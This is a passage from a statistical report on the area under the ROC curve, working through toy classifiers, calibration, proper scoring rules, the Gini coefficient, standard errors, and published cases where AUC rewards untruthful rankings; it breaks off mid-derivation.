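# The area under the ROC curve: why it is not a proper scoring rule, and when it is a valid measure of classification performance

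## Scores, thresholds and the cost of errors

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a classifier ranks cases of one kind above cases of another. A classifier here is any procedure that gives each case a score. Blood tests, bank credit models and neural networks that read X-rays can all be classifiers. A higher score means the case is more likely to be positive, and "positive" means whatever the user is looking for, such as a disease or a fraudulent payment. AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUC of about 0.5.

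ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from the radar engineers who developed these curves in the 1940s. The area under the curve, AUC, is now common in medicine, psychology, credit scoring and machine learning. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, says one attraction of AUC is that it requires no choices from the user, so different researchers get the same number from the same data. But he argues that AUC is incoherent because of what it implies about the cost of errors. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, disagree and defend AUC as a measure of a user's expected loss. A separate complaint is that AUC is not a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a measure on which forecasters do best only by stating the probabilities they believe.

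### From a score to a decision

A classifier turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold t. It flags cases that score at or above t as positive and treats the rest as negative. A positive case that scores below t is a missed positive, and a negative case that scores at or above t is a false alarm. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases that it flags. Medical papers usually use "sensitivity" for TPR and "specificity" for 1 − FPR.

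Take ten cases, four of them positive (P) and six negative (N), and two classifiers that rank them from highest score to lowest, without ties:

- Classifier A: P P N N N P P N N N
- Classifier B: N P P P N N P N N N

Suppose the threshold is just below the second case. Classifier A flags two of the four positives and no negatives, so its TPR is 2/4 and its FPR is 0. Classifier B flags one positive and one negative, so its TPR is 1/4 and its FPR is 1/6. Lowering the threshold can only add flagged cases, so it never reduces either rate.

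The ROC curve plots TPR (vertical) against FPR (horizontal) as the threshold moves from highest to lowest. Flach (2016), in *ROC Analysis*, gives a recipe that needs only the ranking. Start at the bottom left corner, go down the list, and take a step up for each positive case and a step to the right for each negative one. For the two classifiers the steps are these:

| Cases flagged | A: case added | A: TPR | A: FPR | B: case added | B: TPR | B: FPR |
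|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | P | 1/4 | 0 | N | 0 | 1/6 |
| 2 | P | 2/4 | 0 | P | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 3 | N | 2/4 | 1/6 | P | 2/4 | 1/6 |
| 4 | N | 2/4 | 2/6 | P | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| 5 | N | 2/4 | 3/6 | N | 3/4 | 2/6 |
| 6 | P | 3/4 | 3/6 | N | 3/4 | 3/6 |
| 7 | P | 1 | 3/6 | P | 1 | 3/6 |
| 8 | N | 1 | 4/6 | N | 1 | 4/6 |
| 9 | N | 1 | 5/6 | N | 1 | 5/6 |
| 10 | N | 1 | 1 | N | 1 | 1 |

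The ROC curves cross. If no false alarms are allowed, A finds two of the four positives and B finds none. If one is allowed, B finds three and A still finds two. With three or more, both classifiers find all four.

When positive and negative cases share a score, no threshold can separate them, so their steps on the ROC curve merge into one diagonal line. If three positives tie with one negative, for instance, the line goes up three steps and right one.

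The curve depends only on the order of the scores. Classifier A could have ranked its ten cases in the same order with scores from 0.99 down to 0.90 or from 850 down to 300, and the curve would be the same.

### What an error costs

Choosing a threshold requires two more facts that the ROC curve doesn't show. One is the prevalence π, the share of positive cases in the population where the classifier is used, which is 0.4 in the example. The other is the relative cost of the two errors, expressed as the cost proportion c. This is the cost of a missed positive divided by the sum of the costs of a missed positive and a false alarm. At c = 0.5 the two errors are equally bad, and at c = 0.9 a missed positive is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Prevalence and costs together make up the operating condition.

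The expected loss per case at threshold t is then

c·π·(1 − TPR) + (1 − c)·(1 − π)·FPR,

with TPR and FPR taken at t. The product π·(1 − TPR) is the fraction of all cases that are missed positives, and each of them costs c. The product (1 − π)·FPR is the fraction that are false alarms, and each of those costs 1 − c.

Suppose classifier A flags its top two cases and c = 0.9. The loss is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18, all of it from the two positives it misses. Flagging the top seven instead leaves no missed positives and three false alarms, and the loss drops to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03. If false alarms are the worse error, with c = 0.2, flagging two cases gives a loss of 0.04 and flagging seven gives 0.24. The better of the two thresholds therefore depends on c, even though the classifier and its curve stay the same.

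The formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. This is less restrictive than it looks, because the best decision depends only on how much more each error costs than the corresponding correct decision. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows that, for any reasonable table of four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth, a single number captures everything about the costs that affects the best decision. The formula also assumes that every missed positive costs the same, which is a more serious restriction. This is false for card fraud, where approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment.

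The original papers use different notation from this report. Hand labels the positive class 0 and the negative class 1, and gives the positives the lower scores. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do the same, so in both papers F₀(t) is the TPR, F₁(t) is the FPR and π₀ is the prevalence. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also double the loss, so that at equal costs it matches the ordinary error rate. For example, classifier A with its top two cases flagged gets two cases out of ten wrong, so at c = 0.5 its loss is 0.2 on their scale and 0.1 on Hand's. This report uses Hand's scale from here on and notes where a published formula differs.

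### The best threshold for a given cost

Suppose a case has probability p of being positive. Leaving it unflagged costs c if it is positive, which comes to c·p on average. Flagging it costs 1 − c if it is negative, which comes to (1 − c)(1 − p). Flagging is at least as cheap when

(1 − c)(1 − p) ≤ c·p.

Multiplying out the left side produces a term c·p that cancels with the one on the right, leaving p ≥ 1 − c. So the best rule flags a case when its probability of being positive is at least 1 − c. Hand's version, in which c equals the probability that a case at the best threshold is negative, looks different only because of the labels.

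With equal costs, this cut-off is 0.5. With unequal costs, it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of the ADNEX model, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A common recommendation is advanced surgery when the estimate is at least 10%. This means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, so c = 0.9 and 1 − c = 0.1. Clinicians from different countries put the threshold anywhere between 5% and 40%, which corresponds to a c between 0.95 and 0.6, so even experts who agree on the medicine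 may not agree on c.

The same paper warns against the popular shortcut of picking the threshold that maximizes TPR − FPR (the "Youden index"). This ignores the costs of errors and implicitly treats the prevalence as the best threshold. Among the 894 women in the ADNEX validation data, the prevalence was 49%, far above the 10% threshold.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use the term "threshold choice method" for any rule that turns an operating condition into a threshold. "Flag at 1 − c" is one such method, and it works only if the scores are calibrated probabilities.

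### Calibration and discrimination

Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the cases given a probability of 0.3 turn out to be positive. Discrimination is how well the scores separate positive cases from negative ones, whatever scale they are on. A classifier can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or discriminate well but be poorly calibrated.

If all ten cases in the example are given a probability of 0.4, the forecast is perfectly calibrated, because four of the ten are positive, but it doesn't help decide which cases to flag. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* about the "climatological forecast", which assigns every case the same score.

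The opposite failure is common in practice. Naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class, tend to produce probabilities far too close to 0 or 1. Elkan notes that they still tend to rank cases correctly. He proposes leaving the scores unchanged and finding by trial a threshold to use in place of 1 − c.

A user with one fixed cost does not need calibration everywhere. Flores and colleagues point out that it is enough for cases that score above the threshold to have true probabilities above it, and for cases that score below it to have true probabilities below it. Other calibration errors do no harm until a change in costs or prevalence moves the threshold.

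### Proper scoring rules

How to grade the stated probabilities themselves is an old problem in weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters would learn to game the grading system by forecasting something other than what they expected to happen.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as a function that assigns a number to a forecast and the outcome that follows. The rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they truly believe, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure "semi-proper" if the truth gets the best expected value but other answers can get it too. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation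 and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) follows most recent work in treating them as penalties. From here on, scores are penalties, which are more convenient to use alongside a loss, so lower is better.

The best-known example is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of a positive and y is 1 if the case turns out positive and 0 if it does not. Over many cases one takes the average. Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and a forecaster states p. The expected score is

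0.3·(1 − p)² + 0.7·p² = (p − 0.3)² + 0.21.

The squared term is zero only at p = 0.3, so 0.3 is the best answer, with an expected score of 0.21. Stating 0.5 gives 0.25, and stating 0 because the event probably won't happen gives 0.30. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, derives the general result that a forecast that is off by ε adds ε² to the expected score, whatever the true probability. The remaining 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event, and would be only 0.09 for an event with probability 0.1. For this reason Hoessly advises against comparing Brier scores across different populations.

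Brier's own figures are twice as large because he added the squared errors for rain and for no rain. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.3 every time scored 0.42.

If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and y instead of the squared error, the rule fails the test. For a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30%, the expected penalty is then 0.3·(1 − p) + 0.7·p, or 0.3 + 0.4·p. This is smallest at p = 0, so the forecaster would do best to say that rain is impossible.

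The log score, another strictly proper rule, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0 and it occurs, the log score is infinite, while the Brier score is 1.

Classifiers A and B provide only a ranking, without probabilities, and that ranking is enough to compute their AUC. Does AUC reward a forecaster for stating truthful probabilities? Does it measure the quality of the decisions a user makes with the scores when errors have a cost?

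## Computing the area, the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic and the Gini coefficient

Classifiers A and B have crossing ROC curves and the same AUC, 0.75. One can compute this value by adding up the area under the curve, counting pairs of cases or summing ranks.

### Three routes to 0.75

The area under a staircase curve is made up of rectangles, one for each step to the right. With six negative cases, each rectangle is 1/6 wide, and its height is the TPR at that step. A's heights are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1 and 1, so its area is 4.5/6 = 0.75. B's heights are 0, 3/4, 3/4, 1, 1 and 1, which give the same area. B's first rectangle is 1/2 shorter than A's because B's first negative outscores every positive, but its next two are each 1/4 taller.

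Counting pairs gives the area without using the curve. Four positives and six negatives form 24 positive-negative pairs, and each pair in which the positive has the higher score counts as one point. In A, the top two positives each outscore all six negatives and the other two each outscore three, for 6 + 6 + 3 + 3 = 18 points. In B, the count is 5 + 5 + 5 + 3, also 18. Dividing 18 by 24 gives an area of 0.75 for both.

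The rank method needs only one sort. Number the cases from the lowest score (rank 1) to the highest (rank 10). The positives in A hold ranks 10, 9, 5 and 4, and those in B hold 9, 8, 7 and 4. Both sets sum to 28. With n₁ positives and n₀ negatives,

U = (rank sum of the positives) − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2, and AUC = U/(n₁n₀).

Here U = 28 − 10 = 18, so AUC = 18/24. The subtraction works because a positive's rank counts the case itself, the positives below it and the negatives below it. The first two parts together contribute 1 for the lowest positive, 2 for the next and so on up to n₁, for a total of n₁(n₁ + 1)/2. Subtracting this total from the rank sum leaves the number of negatives below each positive, summed over the positives, which is the pair count U. With a million positives and a million negatives, the rank method sorts two million numbers, while the direct count would make a trillion comparisons.

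U is the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic, which statisticians have used since the 1940s to test whether values in one group tend to be larger than values in another, without assuming a particular distribution.

### Ties

Many classifiers give the same score to several cases. Bank ratings come in a few grades, and decision trees give one score to every case in the same leaf. A tied positive and negative count as half a correctly ranked pair, which is the expected result of ordering them by a coin toss.

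Suppose a user of A and B keeps only three grades: high for the top three cases, medium for the next four and low for the last three. Both classifiers have two positives and one negative in the high grade, two of each in the medium grade and three negatives in the low grade. Each high positive scores half a point against the high negative and five points against the other negatives, so the two score 11. Together, the two medium positives score two points from their four ties and six against the low negatives. The total is 19 points, which gives an AUC of 19/24, or 0.79. On the curve, each mixed grade becomes one diagonal segment, and the area under it is a trapezoid. The rank method also works if tied cases share the average of their ranks. The positives then have ranks 9, 9, 5.5 and 5.5, which sum to 29, so U = 29 − 10 = 19.

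Grading has erased every difference between A and B and raised both areas. It counts each mixed pair inside a grade as one half, whatever the order was before. The area rose here because the order inside the grades was worse than chance. That order is usually better than chance, and grading then lowers the area.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, work through a real case. One reader rated CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems on a five-point scale:

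| Rating | 1 (definitely normal) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (definitely abnormal) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal patients | 33 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 58 |
| Abnormal patients | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 33 | 51 |

Each of the 33 normal patients with a rating of 1 ranks below 48 abnormal patients and ties with 3, which gives 33 × (48 + 1.5) = 1,633.5 points. The total for all five ratings is 2,642 points from 2,958 pairs, so the AUC is 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings, assuming that suspicion follows a bell curve in each group, has an area of 0.911. Hanley and McNeil attribute the difference to the coarseness of the rating scale.

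### Why the area equals the pair probability

The agreement between the area and the pair count holds for any scores. Let S₊ be the score of a random positive case and S₋ the score of a random negative one, drawn independently. Pick a score value s and lower the threshold from just above s to s itself. The curve moves right by the share of negatives that score exactly s, which is P(S₋ = s). Meanwhile it climbs in a straight line from P(S₊ > s) to P(S₊ ≥ s), so its average height over that strip is P(S₊ > s) + ½·P(S₊ = s). Multiplying width by average height and adding up the strips gives

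AUC = Σ P(S₋ = s)·[P(S₊ > s) + ½·P(S₊ = s)] = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½·P(S₊ = S₋).

Engelmann, Hayden and Tasche (2003) give essentially this argument for bank ratings in *Measuring the Discriminative Power of Rating Systems*. If scores are continuous, the sum becomes an integral and the tie term disappears. The proof requires no assumption about the shape of the score distributions, which Hanley and McNeil considered its most important feature.

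The interpretation of the area in terms of pairs comes from signal detection theory. In 1966 Green and Swets showed that the area equals the proportion of correct answers in an experiment where an observer is given two stimuli, one noise alone and the other noise plus a signal, and must say which is which. Bamber related the area to the Mann-Whitney statistic in 1975. Hanley and McNeil introduced both results to radiologists, who had mostly been judging ROC curves by eye, and added a standard error that could be calculated without a large computer. Later, in machine learning, Bradley (1997) compared six learning algorithms on six medical data sets in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve in the Evaluation* and recommended AUC over accuracy when a single number is needed.

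### The Gini coefficient

Lenders usually report AUC as the Gini coefficient, 2 × AUC − 1, which is 0.5 for both A and B. According to Kochański (2024), in *The shape of an ROC curve in the evaluation of credit scoring models*, AUC and the Gini coefficient are the standard measures of how well a credit score discriminates. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the ROC curve and the diagonal. It is also the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, here 18/24 − 6/24.

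The Gini coefficient takes its name from economics. In 1912 the Italian statistician Corrado Gini proposed a measure of inequality based on the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of all income received by the poorest part of a population against the size of that part. Credit analysts draw a similar curve, the cumulative accuracy profile. They rank debtors from riskiest to safest and plot the share of all defaulters who are among those flagged against the share of all debtors flagged. In effect it is a Lorenz curve that starts from the rich end, with defaults in place of income and debtors ordered by the classifier's scores.

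Engelmann and colleagues summarize the profile by the accuracy ratio: the area between the profile and the diagonal, divided by the same area for a perfect model. This turns out to be the Gini coefficient again. The share of debtors flagged is π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, where π is the share who default. Plotting TPR against itself gives an area of ½, and plotting it against FPR gives the AUC, so the area under the profile is

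π/2 + (1 − π)·AUC.

Subtracting the ½ below the diagonal leaves an area of (1 − π)(AUC − ½). For a perfect model, whose AUC is 1, this area is (1 − π)/2. The ratio of the first area to the second is 2 × AUC − 1, which does not depend on π. In the example, the areas are 0.15 and 0.30.

The economists' Gini coefficient is a different number from the classifier's. If the ten labels are treated as incomes, with four people earning the same amount and six earning nothing, the inequality is 1 − π = 0.6 for every classifier. The classifier's Gini coefficient is the fraction of that inequality that its ranking recovers. Brauer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Gini Score under Ties and Case Weights*, construct it the same way, taking the denominator from the Lorenz curve. Řezáč and Řezáč (2017), in *Measuring the Quality of Credit Scoring Models*, use "Lorenz curve" as another name for the ROC curve, so it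 helps to check the axes when reading a credit-scoring report. Schechtman and Schechtman, in *The relationship between Gini terminology and the ROC curve*, aim to correct a common error about how the two uses of Gini's name are related.

The Gini coefficient adds no information to AUC. It puts any set of classifiers in the same order, and it doubles both the gaps between them and their standard errors. It also misses the same differences between classifiers. Kochański finds that scoring models with equal AUC can bring a lender different economic benefits, depending on the shape of the curve, and A and B are a small example of this.

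### Readings that need no costs

AUC can be interpreted without mentioning the cost of errors, either as the pair probability or, as Hand notes, as the average TPR when every FPR from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Hand's objection is that interpreting the area as an average loss still brings in an assumption about costs. In the example, both classifiers have a TPR of 1 once the FPR reaches 0.5, so the right half of the plot contributes 0.5 of the total 0.75. Two thirds of the score therefore comes from thresholds that flag at least half of the negatives, and few users would choose such a threshold.

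Hand also considers a screening programme that follows up a fixed share of the population. If every share is equally likely, the average TPR is π/2 + (1 − π)·AUC. This is the area under the credit analysts' profile, and it equals 0.65 for A and B. Unlike this average, AUC does not depend on prevalence, because TPR is calculated only from positives and FPR only from negatives. Replacing each negative in the example with a hundred copies that have the same score lowers the prevalence from 40% to under 1% but leaves the AUC at 0.75.

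Because the AUC doesn't depend on class proportions, researchers can collect as many positive cases as they need, as Hanley and McNeil did with 51 abnormal patients out of 109, and still estimate the AUC for a population where the disease is rare. The AUC also doesn't reward a classifier for ignoring a small class, as accuracy can. In one of Bradley's data sets, on excessive bleeding after heart surgery, 25% of patients were positive by his definition, so predicting that no one would bleed excessively would have been about 75% accurate. The decision tree C4.5 came close to doing this. Its accuracy of 71.7% looked acceptable beside the other algorithms, but its AUC was 0.487, no better than chance.

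The invariance holds only if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. A clinic that sees milder cases than the hospital where researchers tested the classifier may well find a lower AUC, because mild cases are harder to rank above healthy people. Even when the AUC stays the same, it does not show what fraction of the flagged cases are false alarms, which can be nearly all of them when positives are rare.

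Hanley and McNeil deliberately left out prevalence and costs to separate what an imaging method can distinguish from the decisions people make with it. In a 2015 paper for radiologists, Halligan, Altman and Mallett list this omission among the disadvantages of AUC, and add that a change in AUC has little direct meaning for clinicians. An AUC of 0.75 can accurately describe how well a score discriminates, but a doctor can't decide from it alone whether to use the score.

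### Sampling error

An AUC from ten cases is a rough estimate of the AUC in the population. The pair count is what statisticians call a U-statistic, an average over all the combinations one can draw from the samples. Such an average is unbiased and, in large samples, close to normally distributed. But the 24 pairs are not 24 independent observations, since one positive with a lucky high score wins six of them at once. The standard error has to allow for that. Hanley and McNeil, following Bamber, use

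SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁n₀),

where θ is the AUC, Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outrank one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outranks two random negatives. For classifier A, both Q₁ and Q₂ come to 0.625 and the standard error to 0.17. If the pairs were independent, it would be only 0.09. For B, Q₁ is 0.69 and Q₂ is 0.58, and the standard error is again 0.17.

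The usual 95% interval for A then runs from 0.42 to 1.08. The upper limit is impossible because A cannot exceed 1, which indicates that the normal approximation is inaccurate here. Engelmann and colleagues suggest from their numerical trials that the approximation needs at least 50 defaulters.

Readers of a published AUC seldom have the raw scores, so Hanley and McNeil offer the approximations Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ), which tend to overstate the standard error slightly. In the example they also give 0.17. An AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.044 with 40 positives and 40 negatives, and 0.036 with 60 of each. Comparing two classifiers takes larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, a study needs 176 positives and 176 negatives for each classifier.

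Those numbers assume that each classifier sees its own patients. If both score the same patients, they share the luck of the sample, and looking at two separate confidence intervals can mislead. The standard remedy is a method that DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988. For each positive case, compute the share of negatives it outranks, and for each negative the share of positives that outrank it. For the positives in A the shares are 1, 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and for those in B they are 5/6, 5/6, 5/6 and 1/2. The spread of the shares gives the variance of each AUC. How the shares move together, case by case, gives the covariance, and

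Var(difference) = Var(AUC of A) + Var(AUC of B) − 2·Cov.

The covariance between the two AUCs depends on where each case falls in both rankings, so it can't be computed from two rankings that show only the class of each case. If A and B misrank the same patients, the difference between their AUCs varies much less from sample to sample than either AUC does.

### When the model has already seen the data

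*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains that the DeLong method assumes the models are already trained and fixed, and the test cases are a random sample independent of the training data. Its standard error therefore measures how much the estimate would vary across test samples, but not how much it would vary if the model were retrained on other data.

Many studies break the condition by fitting a regression and computing its AUC on the same cases. Lieli and Hsu (2018), in *Using the area under an estimated ROC curve to test the adequacy*, illustrate the problem with a single useless predictor X. Ranking the sample by X gives an AUC slightly above or below 0.5 by chance, and ranking it by −X gives one minus that AUC. The fitted coefficient takes whichever sign fits the sample, so the model's AUC is almost always above 0.5, though less reliably for some skewed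 predictors. A test that assumes chance deviations on both sides of 0.5 therefore rejects the null hypothesis too often.

In Lieli and Hsu's simulations, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% declared a model with one useless predictor better than chance about 10% of the time. The rate was around 35–45% with three useless predictors and over 90% with ten. It was hardly any lower with samples of 5,000 than with samples of 100. Lieli and Hsu point to an influential economics paper on financial crises that tested an in-sample AUC of 0.717 against 0.5 in this way. The crisis model may still be good, since 0.717 is far from 0.5, but the test could not establish that. The usual theory holds again when the model is tested on a separate sample, though the test loses some power.

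When researchers add a predictor to a model that already works, the error goes the other way. The DeLong test on the training data is then too cautious and often misses real improvements, a result that Lieli and Hsu credit to Demler and colleagues. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* recommends testing the new predictor in the regression, with a likelihood ratio or Wald test, without also comparing AUCs. The regression test and the AUC comparison address the same hypothesis, so requiring both to be significant only lowers the chance of finding an improvement.

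Cross-validation trains a model on, say, nine tenths of the data, tests it on the remaining tenth, and rotates until every case has been tested. The results of the different rounds are not independent, because the training sets overlap and each test case helps to train the models for the other rounds. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured how this affects significance tests. They made two copies of a data set, independently scrambled the labels of the same fraction of cases in each, and trained the same algorithm on both, so that neither model had a real advantage. On one ecological data set, DeLong's test at the 5% level found a difference 21% of the time after a single run of tenfold cross-validation. Researchers often repeat cross-validation to make their estimates more stable, but after 30 repetitions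 the test found a difference 77% of the time, because each repetition adds rows to the test without adding any cases.

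## Testing whether the area rewards truthful probabilities

A forecaster who wants a good Brier score does best by stating the probabilities they believe. AUC, however, depends only on the order of the probabilities, so the true ones score no better than any others in the same order. The true order usually has the best expected AUC, but *A note on the use of empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (Byrne, 2016) gives cases in which a false order does better. People who say that AUC is not a proper scoring rule may mean either of these things, or more basically that AUC does not score single forecasts.

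### One number for a whole set of cases

The Brier score assigns a penalty to each forecast. If classifier A gives its top case a probability of 0.9 and the case turns out positive, the penalty is 0.01, regardless of the other nine cases. AUC doesn't score cases individually. A's top case is ranked correctly in six of the 24 pairs, but only because the sample contains six negatives to compare it with. If the cases in a sample are all positive or all negative, there are no pairs and AUC is undefined.

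AUC fits Gneiting and Raftery's definition of a scoring rule only if the whole set of cases counts as one outcome, which is how Byrne treats it. Ten events have 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes, and a complete forecast would give each combination a probability. Byrne requires only the ten events' separate probabilities or a ranking of the events by likelihood. A measure is proper for probabilities if no other ten numbers give a better expected score than the true probabilities, and proper for rankings if no other ranking gives a better expected score than the one the true probabilities produce.

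The average Brier score is strictly proper for probabilities in this setting, even when the events depend on one another. Each penalty involves only one event's probability, so the forecaster can choose each of the ten probabilities separately. AUC compares events with each other, so dependence between them can matter.

### Increasing transformations

Suppose classifier A gives its ten cases the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. They add up to 4, which is the actual number of positives. Now divide them all by ten. With a cost proportion of 0.8, the best rule flags a case when its probability is at least 0.2, and the results are these:

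| | Original probabilities | Divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Cases flagged at c = 0.8 | 7 | 0 |
| Loss per case at c = 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

The shrunken probabilities have a worse Brier score than the 0.24 a forecaster would get by giving every case 0.4. They also lead the user to miss all four positives. The AUC is the same because dividing by ten keeps the cases in order, as does any other strictly increasing transformation, such as squaring the probabilities. For any list of probabilities there is a different list with the same AUC, so AUC cannot be strictly proper for probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with the ovarian tumour model, whose AUC is 0.91. Dividing its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but doctors following the 10% threshold would then advise even women at extremely high risk against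 advanced surgery.

Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, distorted a classifier's probabilities in this way on a set of music clips labelled by emotion. The ranking measures did not change, but the Brier score and the mean absolute error changed in opposite directions, which is possible because the absolute error is not a proper score.

The transformation has to be the same for every case. Suppose the top two cases in A came from a clinic whose software reports a tenth of the right probability. Their scores would be 0.09 and 0.08, each would outrank one negative instead of six, and the AUC would fall from 0.75 to 0.33. Miscalibration that differs between groups therefore affects AUC when the groups are ranked together. Prati and Johari simulated five classes of cases, each with its own increasing transformation of the scores. The AUC of the pooled scores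 was on average 0.072 below the weighted average of the within-class AUCs. When all five classes used a common scale, the typical difference was 0.002.

Because AUC does not depend on the scale of the probabilities, forecasters can report it alongside a proper score. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) evaluates forecasts of the monsoon's onset with AUC, the Brier score and the ranked probability score, and notes that better calibration alone does not raise the AUC.

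### A false ranking that beats the true one

AUC could still be proper for rankings. For U, the raw count of correctly ordered pairs, this is easy to show. Take two events i and j with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ. Ranking i above j wins a point if i happens and j does not, and ranking j above i wins a point in the opposite case. The chances of those two cases differ by

P(i happens, j does not) − P(j happens, i does not) = pᵢ − pⱼ,

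because the chance that both happen is part of pᵢ and of pⱼ and cancels out. Every pair therefore earns more on average with the likelier event on top, and ranking by the true probabilities achieves this for all pairs at once. The argument holds however the events depend on one another, so U is proper for rankings.

AUC divides U by n₁n₀, the number of positive-negative pairs, which the forecaster does not know in advance. With four events, there are 4 pairs if two of the events happen and 3 if one or three do. Each correctly ordered pair therefore adds 1/4 or 1/3 to the AUC, and a forecaster can raise their expected AUC by ranking events higher if they tend to happen when there are few pairs.

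Byrne gives an example with four events. Events 1 and 2 happen together with probability 1/2, event 3 happens alone with probability 7/16, and event 4 happens alone with probability 1/16. The truthful ranking therefore ties events 1 and 2 for first, followed by event 3 and then event 4. The false ranking moves event 3 to the top and keeps the others in the same order.

| What happens | Probability | Pairs | Truthful: pairs won | Truthful: AUC | False: pairs won | False: AUC |
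|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Event 3 | 7/16 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 |
| Event 4 | 1/16 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected AUCs are

truthful: 1/2 × 1 + 7/16 × 1/3 = 31/48, or about 0.65,

false: 1/2 × 1/2 + 7/16 × 1 = 33/48, or about 0.69.

Moving event 3 to the top loses two pairs if events 1 and 2 happen and gains two pairs if event 3 happens. The loss is more likely, so the expected U falls from 39/16 to 37/16. The expected AUC rises, however, because the two gained pairs are two thirds of the three available, while the two lost pairs are only half of four.

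Prati and Johari prove that the truthful order is always best for two or three events, but that for every larger number there is a set of dependent events for which an untruthful order has a higher expected AUC. When some events happen and others do not, two events always give one pair of an event that happened and one that did not, and three events always give two such pairs. Dividing by the number of pairs therefore does not change which order is best.

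Byrne's other example is closer to an ordinary prediction task. A forecaster must rank 100 cases, ten of which have a certain feature. The forecaster thinks two models are equally likely to be right. In Model 1, the chance of being positive is 0.4 for a case with the feature and 0.5 for a case without it. In Model 2, the chances are 0.95 and 0.9. Averaging the models gives 0.675 with the feature and 0.7 without it, so the honest ranking puts the ten cases last. Its expected AUC is 0.496, lower than the 0.504 expected from the opposite ranking.

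The number of pairs again explains the result. Model 1 gives about 49 positives and 51 negatives, which make 2,500 pairs. Model 2 gives about 90 positives and 10 negatives, which make 900 pairs, so each pair counts for nearly three times as much in the AUC under Model 2. Putting the ten cases first gives an AUC of about 0.48 if Model 1 is right and 0.53 if Model 2 is, and the gain under Model 2 outweighs the loss under Model 1.

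Other ranking measures can have the same flaw if they divide by a quantity that depends on the outcomes. One is nDCG, a standard measure for search results. It gives more credit to relevant items near the top, then divides by the most credit that any ranking could have earned. In an example from Prati and Johari, item 1 alone is relevant with probability 0.45, items 2 and 3 together with probability 0.54, and item 2 alone with probability 0.01. Ranking the items by their true probabilities of relevance gives the order 2, 3, 1, which has an expected nDCG of 0.775, but the order 1, 2, 3 has a higher expected nDCG of 0.831.

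### When the true ranking is best

If the forecaster knows in advance how many cases will be positive, n₁n₀ is a constant. AUC is then U divided by a constant, so it is proper for rankings. Byrne points to a Kaggle prediction contest in which entrants were told that exactly half of 8,960 links in a social network existed and had to predict which ones. The monsoon forecasts may also meet the condition. Each forecast gives a probability to several date ranges, and each range counts as a separate case. The onset falls in only one range, so if the ranges cover every possible date, the number of positives equals the number of forecasts.

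Independence between the cases is also enough. For two cases i and j, let wᵢⱼ be the expected contribution to AUC from ranking i above j. The contribution is 1/(n₁n₀) when i is positive and j is negative, and zero otherwise. If i is positive and j is negative, then n₁ = 1 + R₁ and n₀ = 1 + R₀, where R₁ and R₀ count the positives and negatives among the remaining cases. When all the cases are independent, the remaining ones do not depend on i and j, so

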